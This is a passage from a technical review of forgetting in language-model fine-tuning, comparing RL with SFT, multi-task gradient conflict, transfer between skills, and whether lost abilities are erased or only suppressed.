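| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own current attempts | No | Low |
| SimPO | Outside | Yes | High |
| SFT | Outside | No | High |

The source of the answers explained the difference in forgetting. The researchers also checked a suggestion that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. They traced the small number of changed weights to the low-precision number format used in training, which rounded small changes away. With a more precise format, the models performed the same and the changes were no longer concentrated in a few weights.

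### On-policy data in larger models

*Retaining by Doing*, by Chen, Razin and colleagues, makes a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the results for the two larger models in points. The loss is the average drop in score on tasks the model was not trained on, so a negative loss is an improvement.

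| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

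SFT on Countdown also damaged the Llama model's ordinary conversation. A judge preferred its replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 0% after SFT, and 42.0% after RL.

Chen and colleagues also attribute the effect to on-policy data. Removing RL's penalty for moving away from the parent made little difference in most cases. An older RL method with no advantage term learned less but forgot about as little. SFT on correct answers that the parent had written before training still caused a great deal of forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of every pass through the data, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL, which extends Shenfeld and colleagues' image-network result to language models.

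The heavy forgetting after training on the parent's own answers is hard to reconcile with the KL explanation. By the derivation above, those answers are samples from the nearest perfect solution, so SFT on them should have caused little forgetting. Yet the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points after SFT on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after RL. A likely reason is that the parent wrote only five answers per prompt. Two passes at a high learning rate can fit such a small sample so closely that the model ends up far from the distribution that produced it. The measured divergence was 39.3 for SFT on the model's own answers and 4.1 for RL, which fits this explanation.

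Chen and colleagues explain the difference in terms of modes, which are separate clusters of likely outputs. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), which is large when the model gives little probability to something the target produces. RL with a penalty for moving away from the parent model minimises KL(model ‖ target), which is large when the model produces outputs the target rarely does. They simulated both with bell curves, using one cluster for old knowledge and another for the new task. When a single curve had to cover both clusters, RL lost more of the old cluster than SFT (0.70 of the overlap against 0.64). When the model had a curve for each cluster, SFT lost 0.12, while RL moved the new curve into place and left the old one mostly alone. When the new target was much further away, RL began to forget too.

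Part of this advantage comes from the choice of target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a similar two-cluster model in which the RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour. The target for SFT on new data alone does not include it, so the SFT optimum gives the old behaviour no weight.

### How well KL predicts forgetting elsewhere

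Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL on the new task and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across all their models, methods and datasets. KL therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in Shenfeld and colleagues' results. Much of the correlation comes from RL having both the smallest divergences and the smallest losses. Divergence can also be misleading when comparing forgetting across tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 0.9 points after RL on Countdown with a divergence of 34.9, but 14.0 points after SFT on its own MMLU answers with a divergence of 3.0.

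*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, in which a larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset. On the other dataset, the correlation was often negative, though each correlation rests on only six results. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives more support to the KL account. It reports that models fine-tuned on school mathematics with a range of settings scored lower on safety and helpfulness as the divergence grew, and that larger models lost less.

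Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that D measures the wrong thing, because forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on old tasks. They derive this bound:

change in average score on an old task ≤ B √(H × D_old / 2)

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D_old is the average divergence per token on the old task. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of 200 tokens, a D_old of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. A D_old of 0.01 allows a loss of 100 percentage points, which is the full range, so the bound gives no information. Divergence on the new task can stand in for D_old only when the two tasks have similar prompts.

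Luo, Wang and colleagues also found that models can forget heavily under RL. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Models trained with either RL or SFT lost much of what they had learned on earlier tasks, and a KL penalty on the current task didn't help. The researchers suspect that earlier studies of such models understated forgetting by using old datasets, which may have been in the models' pretraining data. Skills learned a few stages earlier in fine-tuning may also be more fragile than those built up in pretraining over trillions of words, which would help explain why the text-only studies found little forgetting.

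KL can be a misleading measure of forgetting, even on old tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant et al., 2026) found that an RL-trained Qwen2.5-3B model forgot less than an SFT model, although its outputs on the retention tests had moved further from the parent's. The RL run continued from the SFT model, however, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. Rising divergence can be a reason to test older abilities, but measuring it can't replace those tests.

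### The effect of the teacher's wording

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way that training on another model's correct answers could do harm. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all right answers to 2 + 2. SFT trains the model to favor the other model's wording, while RL rewards all three equally.

In their simple mathematical model, each possible answer has a score with one part for meaning and one for style, and the language model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose that for some prompt three ways of writing "no" each score 1.0 and three ways of writing "yes" each score 0.8, so the model correctly answers no. A teacher that always uses one particular "yes" could raise that wording's score by 0.5 and lower the other two by 0.25 each. The average for "yes" is still 0.8, but the favoured wording now scores 1.3, so the model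 gives the wrong answer. This happens only if the teacher is stricter about the wording of "yes" than of "no", since otherwise the score of the favoured "no" would rise as well.

Liang and colleagues prove that SFT introduces errors in this way even when the model begins with none and every training answer is correct, while RL introduces none. The proof covers a linear model that gives single-word answers. The errors fade with enough training, so the result describes the course of learning more than its final outcome.

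Evidence from language models fits the idea that a mismatch between teacher and student matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models trained by SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B forgot broadly. Qwen3-14B, from the same family as the teacher, forgot less and beat the RL-trained models on a set of hard science questions.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, blame the fixed answers themselves. As a model learns, it may settle on correct solutions that differ from the supplied ones, and SFT keeps pulling it back. Their run of Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics shows the cost:

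| Training step | Loss on held-out mathematics answers | Mathematics accuracy | Accuracy on science questions (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| 500 | 0.92 | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 61.2% | 49.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 62.4% | 45.2% |

Khan and colleagues link the forgetting to the rise in held-out loss after step 1,000, when the model starts to drift away from answers it hasn't seen. But the model lost 14.6 of the 21.7 points on science questions before then, while held-out loss was still falling. Drift may explain the later forgetting, but something else caused most of the drop.

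One way to reduce forgetting from SFT is to save ten copies of the model during an ordinary SFT run, have each copy answer the training prompts, and train a fresh copy of the parent model mostly on those answers. This reduced forgetting without a scorer, although RL still caused less forgetting.

### Whether better settings close the gap

Joshi and colleagues dispute the claim that SFT forgets because its data is off-policy. They got SFT to match RL without forgetting in the worst case from the table above, where Llama 3.1 8B had lost 38.5 points.

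The same result held in a harder test, which trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use. With a high learning rate in the second stage, the model reached 64.3% on tool use but lost much of its chemistry. With a lower rate and smaller batches, it learned tool use and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as under self-distillation, the on-policy method described earlier. Self-distillation also caused severe forgetting at some settings, so on-policy data doesn't guarantee retention, but it did make retention less sensitive to the settings.

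These results show that off-policy data alone isn't enough to cause severe forgetting. They don't show that SFT matches RL in general, because Joshi and colleagues mostly compared SFT with self-distillation and reran RL in only a few settings. The lower learning rate must also let the model learn enough, which it didn't in Chen and colleagues' low-rate runs, but those runs didn't use smaller batches. On the related question of generalization, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can carry over to new problems as well as RL does if the training data is suitable and plentiful.

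The evidence from more widely used models is mixed. Tang and colleagues found that RL reduced instruction following only negligibly in a group of published reasoning models, but they did not test whether those models lost any other earlier abilities. Harmon and colleagues reported similar behaviour under RL and supervised fine-tuning, and the Qwen mathematics model trained partly with RL was among the worst in their study.

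The controlled comparisons of RL and SFT mostly involve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with a few at 12 to 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT showed the same trade-off in chemistry at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but they didn't run RL at the larger sizes. At these scales, there is good evidence that RL usually causes little forgetting across a wide range of settings. It is not yet known whether this holds for the largest models or for long RL runs on a single narrow skill.

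RL is worth trying when a program can score the answers and the parent model already solves some of the problems. SFT at a low learning rate takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate its own training data, but it needs a more careful search for settings. SFT on answers that the model rewrites at each pass falls between the two in compute, and it still needs a way to discard wrong answers.

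## Training on several skills at once: when they help and when they hurt each other

In joint training, a developer mixes examples of several skills into one run, so no skill comes last and overwrites the others. The skills can help each other, but they can also compete for the same weights, and the model may end up worse at each skill than if it had been trained on them separately. Studies have found that which skills help or hurt each other varies between models, and that the similarity of two skills is a weak predictor of the effect.

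### Gradient conflict

With two tasks, joint training usually minimises the sum of the two losses, so each step follows the sum of the two gradients. By the first-order rule, the sign of the gradients' dot product decides whether a small step on one task helps or harms the other. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them:

cos φ = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|)

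The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative.

Negative cosines between gradients are common even within one kind of training. *GUPO* (2026) compared gradients from different prompts in the same batches of an RL run, and 262 of 563 pairs (46.5%) had a negative cosine. Noisy gradients pointing in unrelated directions would have a negative cosine about half the time, so one negative cosine is little evidence that two skills are incompatible.

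Conflict between task gradients also does no harm by itself, because a small step down the summed gradient still lowers the total loss. Yu and colleagues argue that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply upward along the step. The longer gradient then sets the direction, and the curvature makes the step lower that task's loss less, and raise the other's more, than expected from the gradients.

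### Removing the conflict by projection

Yu and colleagues' remedy, called PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other one. For two tasks it works as follows:

1. Calculate each task's gradient separately.
2. If their dot product is zero or positive, leave both gradients alone.
3. If it is negative, replace g_A with g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B, which is at right angles to g_B. Do the same to g_B, using the original g_A.
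4. Add the two results and take the step.

Suppose task A's gradient is (6, 2) and task B's is (−2, 1). The dot product is −10, and the squared lengths are 40 and 5. Task A's gradient becomes (6, 2) + 2 × (−2, 1) = (2, 4), and task B's becomes (−2, 1) + 0.25 × (6, 2) = (−0.5, 1.5). With a learning rate of 0.01, the first-order rule gives these changes in loss:

| Method | Summed gradient | Task A | Task B | Total |
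|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (4, 3) | −0.30 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Projection | (1.5, 5.5) | −0.20 | −0.025 | −0.225 |

Projection stops the harm to task B but lowers the total loss slightly less than the plain step does. When the loss curves sharply, projection lowers the total more. For example, if task A's loss has a second derivative of 200 along the first weight, the plain step moves that weight by 0.04, which adds ½ × 200 × 0.04² = 0.16 to the loss and leaves a total fall of 0.09. The projected step moves the weight by 0.015, which adds 0.02 and leaves a total fall of 0.20.

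Yu and colleagues tested the method on images and simulated robots, but not on language models. With projection, a single network learned about 70% of 50 robot-arm tasks, while the same RL method without it failed on at least half. Separate networks for each task eventually matched that result, but they needed about 15 million more samples.

The method's theory is limited too. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex losses, training either reaches the best solution or stops at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. With more tasks, the method compares each gradient with the others in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this order affects the result and that the method has no clear objective at each step.

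RL on language models adds difficulties of its own. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others, so simple mixing favours them even though their performance gains are no larger. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) points out that most methods for resolving conflict come from supervised training and don't account for tasks on which many prompts produce no gradient, as happens in GRPO when every attempt gets the same score. Gradients from small groups of attempts are also noisy, so *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2026) recasts projection as a statistical estimate of the best direction.

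*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect less interference under RL. It assumes that every answer's gradient contains a component shared by all tasks. SFT averages these gradients, so the shared component remains and couples the tasks. GRPO weights them by advantages that sum to zero, so the shared component cancels. However, the shared component gives SFT gradients from different tasks a positive cosine, which under the first-order rule means that the tasks help each other. The argument shows that SFT couples tasks more strongly, but concluding that they conflict requires further assumptions.

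### Early studies of good and bad partners

Similar tasks do not always train well together, though many researchers expected them to. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* by training a network on every possible combination of five image tasks. They compared each pair with two separate networks that used the same total computation. In a small network, estimating depth and estimating which way surfaces face did slightly worse together than separately, although both concern three-dimensional shape. The best pair was estimating surface direction and finding edges in the flat image.

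The pattern did not carry over to a larger network. On average, joint training on pairs worsened performance by 1.2% in the smaller network but improved it by 13.5% in the larger one, and the effects of particular pairs were almost uncorrelated between the two (r = 0.08). The effects were also one-sided. Training with surface direction improved the partner task in 15 of 16 cases, but performance on surface direction itself tended to get worse. At any one setting of the weights, a small training step on either task has the same effect on the other, but the effects of a whole training run can differ.

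Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *ExT5*, ran a similar study on a language model. They sorted tasks into eight families, fine-tuned a model on each pair of families, and measured how well it did on each family with each of the seven possible partners. They compared these results with fine-tuning on one family alone. The paired model did worse in 21 of the 56 cases when both models saw the same amount of that family's data, and in 38 cases when both used the same total computation.

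In that study, the closed-book question family, which requires facts from memory, was especially close to the reading comprehension family, which requires answers from a supplied passage.

| Partner in training | Closed-book score | Reading comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| None, same data | 14.7 | 62.9 |
| None, same computation | 20.0 | 65.6 |
| Summarisation | 7.8 | 65.4 |
| Common-sense questions | 16.5 | 66.0 |
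| The other of these two families | 10.3 | 66.4 |

Closed-book training improved reading comprehension, but reading comprehension training cut the closed-book score by 30%, possibly because it rewards finding the answer in the prompt, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. Training on summarisation, which also works from a supplied text, lowered the closed-book score even more.

Aribandi and colleagues then pretrained a model on the 48 tasks in the four families that had helped most in fine-tuning, and it scored 76.4 on a set of language-understanding tests. Models pretrained on 55 randomly chosen tasks averaged 77.0, and one pretrained on all 107 scored 79.9. Which tasks helped in fine-tuning was therefore a poor guide to which would help in pretraining, where variety mattered more.

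### Mixing mathematics, code and conversation

*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of fine-tuning LLaMA models on school mathematics, code and general conversations. Some models learned all three together, while others learned code first, then mathematics, then conversation. In another method, the models learned code and mathematics together, then conversation with 1/256 of the code and mathematics data mixed in.

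| Model and test | That skill alone | All three mixed | In sequence | Sequence with a little old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 49.1 | 47.5 | 31.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, code | 18.4 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| 13B, mathematics | 51.4 | 50.9 | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| 13B, code | 17.1 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| 33B, mathematics | 57.9 | 56.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| 33B, code | 26.8 | 18.9 | 24.8 | 25.0 |

Training on a mixture of skills lowered mathematics scores by at most 1.6 points, while training on the skills in sequence lowered them by 11 to 18. The code results are harder to interpret. Mixing lowered the 33B model's score by 7.9 points but raised the 13B model's by 2.4. The code test has only 164 problems, so the 33B model's drop amounts to 13 problems.

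The effect of mixing skills depended on the amount of data. With 1/256 of each dataset, training on the mixture usually worked better than training on one skill alone, and larger models gained more from it in mathematics and conversation. With the full datasets, the mixture was usually worse. For the 7B model, the change came between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. Standley and colleagues found the opposite with images, where most pairs of tasks did worse when trained together on 5% of the data. Their networks were not pretrained, which may be why having few examples affected them differently.

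Dong and colleagues traced part of the conflict to examples similar in subject but different in form. Changing the amount of conversation data barely affected mathematics scores but made code scores fluctuate. The conversations contained some code, in a different format from the code dataset. When the researchers removed the conversations that involved code or mathematics, cutting 86,000 examples to 63,000, the conflict at full data volume shrank but didn't disappear.

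### Whether mathematics training improves other abilities

Developers rely heavily on mathematics problems to train reasoning because the answers are easy to check, and many hope the gains will carry over to other skills. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. They trained one version with SFT on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, and another with RL that rewarded correct answers.

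| Test | Parent | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health-care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

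RL on mathematics raised scores on all the other tests, while SFT raised scores in science and planning and lowered the rest. Some of these changes have little to do with reasoning. The parent model had no instruction tuning and scored 10.7% on multiple-choice planning questions, which is below chance, so much of the gain there probably came from learning to give a usable answer. The SFT model's 2.3% on HaluEval is too low for a lack of knowledge alone to explain.

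The comparison of SFT and RL is also uneven. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-5 for SFT and 1e-6 for RL, and Lin and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed heavy losses from SFT even at 5e-6. Huan and colleagues' survey of published models has the same weakness, since each developer chose different settings. In that survey, gains in mathematics came with gains on other reasoning tests in 14 of 15 models. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models got worse and five of the six RL models improved.

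Their main measure, the Transferability Index, divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics. A low starting score inflates the relative gain. Planning alone accounts for 87% of the RL model's total relative gain on other reasoning tests, so the raw scores are a better guide.

Other studies of RL found narrower transfer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on a logic puzzle raised a base model's score on a standard mathematics test to 68.4%, almost matching the instruction-tuned version, but puzzle training often lowered coding scores. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports an average gain of 8.2% in mathematics from training on a set of puzzle games. The gain was largest on medium-difficulty problems and negligible or slightly negative on the easiest and hardest ones. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain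 Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training in one domain helped on easier tests in others, made little difference on hard ones, and caused no strong interference.

Training on one skill sometimes barely affects another. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), only RL on logic problems brought a model to about 97% on a logic test, while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%. Transfer was also asymmetric and depended on the order of training. For instance, training on mathematics first added 2.5 points to the later gain in science.

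### What makes the effect positive or negative

Shared sub-skills explain many of the gains. Mathematics and logic puzzles both require a model to carry constraints through several steps, and practice on either can strengthen that ability. But sharing parts of the network can also cause harm. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as judging sentiment and translating. The researchers estimated which internal components each task relied on, then fine-tuned on one task and tested the other. Performance on the other task fell more when the pair shared more components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss, which suggests that changes to those components caused some of it. Overlap therefore increases one task's effect on another,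 and the effect is good or bad depending on whether both tasks need the same change.

Training on a little data mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while training on a lot reshapes the weights to suit one dataset. Each skill's share of the data also matters. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding code to pretraining helped several kinds of reasoning, but making code more than three-quarters of the data badly lowered scores on knowledge tests. Based on its own experiments, the paper disputes how much of the reasoning benefit comes from code.

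Skills should compete less for weights in larger models, and *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that positive transfer grew with model size. Dong and colleagues' 33B model is an exception because it lost the most on code, but that result is noisy.

Training on a useful skill can still hurt other tasks because of the form of the training answers. Huan and colleagues counted how many tokens in a model's reply the parent model would have ranked differently. When they asked for a resignation email, the RL model's reply contained 14 such tokens and the SFT model's contained 158, including many like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a long mathematical solution. The SFT model had learned to deliberate on every task, which makes it worse at short tasks with strict formatting rules.

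### Predicting the effect beforehand

Similarity of subject matter is a poor predictor of whether training on one skill will help with another. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) measured how similar training sets and tests were in wording and found a correlation of only 0.11 with the gains from fine-tuning, which could be due to chance. Results from one model may not apply to its successor either. In *How code helps different tasks?* (2026), a study of six models, training on everyday utility code helped Llama 3.1 with mathematics of medium difficulty more than training on dynamic programming did, but the reverse was true for Llama 3.2.

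Direct measurement works better but takes more compute. One approach takes a trial gradient step on task A, records the change in task B's loss, and repeats this throughout a run. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that the result varies widely from step to step but is stable when averaged over the whole run. Another approach is to train a model on each task separately and test every model on every task. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) did this for 309 tasks, using a LoRA version of Qwen2-7B for each, which required 95,481 evaluations. Adding a task later requires one more training run and two evaluations for each existing task. The relationships between tasks also change during training, as *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) notes, so these measurements go out of date.

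*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) offers the most promising way to predict, before any fine-tuning, how training on one domain will affect performance on others. The method uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to identify the features that the fine-tuning data is likely to shift. It then measures how closely those features relate to other domains. The resulting scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance, which would account for about half of the variation. The scores could help a developer choose which tests to run first, but they leave too much unexplained to replace testing.

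Adjusting the data mixture according to the training loss can hurt the skill the training is meant to improve. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) reports that the kinds of task a model learned most readily were not the ones that most helped its coding. A program that adjusted the mixture according to the loss cut the most relevant source to under 5% of the data within 5,000 steps, and the resulting model did worse at code than models trained on fixed mixtures.

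### Strong negative transfer between related skills

None of these studies produced a model that was strong at one skill and nearly incapable of another that depends on the same abilities. The closest cases were partial losses. Training on reading comprehension lowered the closed-book score of Aribandi and colleagues' small model by 30%, and mixing skills in training lowered the code score of Dong and colleagues' 33B model by about the same share. In Huan and colleagues' study, SFT on mathematics lowered the programming score by 26%, but RL on the same problems raised it by 37%, so the drop wasn't caused by an inherent conflict between mathematics and programming.

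## Whether a lost ability is erased or only suppressed

A model may score lower after fine-tuning because the training erased an ability or only suppressed it. If the ability is erased, the supporting information is no longer in the weights and the model would have to learn it again. If it is suppressed, the model no longer shows it, but a little effort brings it back. The 26% fall in programming that Huan and colleagues measured after SFT on mathematics could be either. A developer who wants to restore the ability needs to know which happened, because that determines how much effort it will take, and one who claims that a model can no longer do something dangerous has to show that the ability is erased.

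Accuracy can't distinguish an erased ability from a suppressed one because it depends only on the answer the model ranks first. Suppose a model has to name a person's home town. Its scores, before they are turned into probabilities, are 5 for Boston, 3 for Denver and 1 for Lisbon, and Boston is right. Fine-tuning on people who all come from European cities then adds 5 to the score of every European city. Lisbon now has 6, so the model gives the wrong answer, and it may do the same for every American in the test. But it still ranks Boston above Denver, and subtracting 5 from the European cities would correct all the answers. If the fine-tuning had instead shifted the American cities by a different random amount for each person, no single correction would work.

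*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traces the distinction between erasure and suppression to psychology, where Tulving and Pearlstone separated stored from accessible memories in 1966. Small neural networks of the late 1980s also showed "savings", relearning forgotten material faster than they had first learned it.

### Prompts, probes and relearning

The quickest way to test whether an ability is only suppressed is to change the prompt. Palit and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan restored lost abilities in language models this way. Their explanation is that a general model has to infer from the prompt which of its many tasks to perform. Fine-tuning on one task can make the model treat other prompts as requests for that task too, while the skills those prompts call for remain in the weights. The nutrition models described earlier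 behaved as though every input were a meal, giving even "Hello, world!" a carbohydrate value.

A lost ability that returns under a new prompt was still in the model, but one that doesn't return may be there too, because the experimenter may not have found the right prompt.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read some piece of information from the model's internal activations. Its success can show that the information is present, but the model may still be unable to use it in an answer. A probe can also succeed because it learned the task from its own training examples, so experimenters need to test it on cases unlike those.

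In a relearning test, the experimenter trains the fine-tuned model briefly on the lost ability and compares its progress with that of a model that never had it. The result can be expressed as a saving:

saving = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps to learn afresh)

If a fresh model needs 10,000 steps to learn an ability and the fine-tuned one needs 500 to relearn it, the saving is 95%. But a network with random weights also lacks grammar, vocabulary and everything else, so a fine-tuned model may easily learn faster without remembering the ability in question. A fairer comparison is a model trained on everything except that ability. If the retraining examples contain the test answers, the test will measure new learning.

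### Old facts that survived the training

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a relearning test that avoids re-teaching the answers. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them and then taught it to answer questions about the same people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps and later rose slowly to about 20%.

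To test whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model saved during training, gave each one a single pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero on the second half, because the first half didn't contain them. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. The short retraining therefore recovered all but about 4 of the roughly 80 points that the model had appeared to lose. The original loss and the recovered score use different measures, but the recovered score counts only exact answers, which is stricter, so scoring probably doesn't explain the difference.

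Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undo the model's "task alignment", its ability to apply its stored knowledge to a particular kind of question. Preventing the loss was harder than reversing it. Freezing the model's lower layers during later training raised accuracy on earlier tasks from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had stopped refusing harmful requests after a small fine-tuning run. Training it on ten refusals raised its refusal rate from 0% to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of a surviving ability, because ten examples might teach a uniform behaviour like refusing to a model that had never learned it, whereas they couldn't teach the birthdays of thousands of people.

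In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly, including some compiled from a program into network weights. One of these counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a second letter, using strings in which the second letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the first. If the difference is always 2, the model can keep counting the first letter and add 2. For a string with three of the first letter, it then outputs 5, which is correct in the training data but wrong if the string breaks the pattern.

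Jain and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper". Removing a few weights or neurons often brought back the old behaviour, linear probes could still read out the old answers, and a few steps of further training restored the ability. They also found evidence for this in models trained on simple stories. By their generous definition, however, a model has an ability if a linear readout from any layer gives the right output, whether or not the model uses that output in its answers. They also studied fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining, which favours small changes.

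### Fast suppression and slow erasure in an artificial grammar

These experiments show that abilities can survive fine-tuning, but not how long they last. Luo, Lee and colleagues, whose grammar experiments appear in the first section, measured how much ability the model lost over very long runs, both in its output and internally.

Luo and colleagues' grammar produces sequences of 16 tokens. It starts with one of 24 symbols, replaces it with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with another pair, and so on for four rounds. At every level, each symbol can be replaced by any of six interchangeable pairs. A sequence involves 15 replacements, so the grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵, or about 11 trillion, sequences. Luo and colleagues trained a 12.6-million-parameter model on this grammar for a million steps. Then they deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and continued training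 on sequences from the reduced grammar, which allows only one in 32,768 of the original sequences. The new data contained no new rules, and nothing in the loss specifically penalized the deleted ones.

Luo and colleagues measured behaviour by letting the model write sequences and counting how many replacements used a deleted rule. This share fell from one half to nearly zero. Rules at the lowest level, which join neighbouring tokens, fell out of use first, and each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. They relate this to the training signal, which is weaker for higher-level rules because those rules have a weaker statistical link to the next token. Their theory strictly covers only the lowest level.

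To measure what the model retained internally, one test compared its activations on a sequence with those on the same sequence after one kept pair was replaced by a deleted synonym. In the parent model the activations were almost identical, because synonyms predict the same continuation. They stayed almost identical long after the model had stopped writing the deleted rules, and diverged only after orders of magnitude more steps. A linear probe gave the same result. It was trained only on kept rules and tested on deleted ones, so it couldn't have learned the deleted rules itself. The model also kept predicting well from contexts that contained deleted rules until its internal representations began to decay.

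The same experiment shows why a prompt test can miss an ability the model still has. When Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it interpreted that half correctly but generated the second half almost entirely with kept rules.

### What the learning rate does to each

The time taken to suppress behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time to lose the representations was proportional to 1/η². The difference comes from how weight changes add up. Adam changes each weight by about η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the data keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, most of them cancel, and the weight typically moves only about η√t. Moving a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps when the pushes are consistent and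 about (d/η)² when they are random.

For a weight to move 0.01, the numbers are:

| Learning rate | Steps with consistent pushes | Steps with random pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00005 | 200 | 40,000 |

Halving the learning rate doubles the time until an ability is suppressed and quadruples the time until it is erased. A lower rate therefore lengthens the period in which the ability is missing from the output but intact in the weights.

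A lower learning rate η also reduces the damage that has built up by the time the behaviour changes. Suppression takes c/η steps for some constant c, and random drift over that many steps is η√(c/η), or √(cη). Halving η therefore cuts the drift by about 29%. This may be another reason why low rates preserve general ability at the same training loss, besides avoiding the overshooting that Rofin and colleagues describe.

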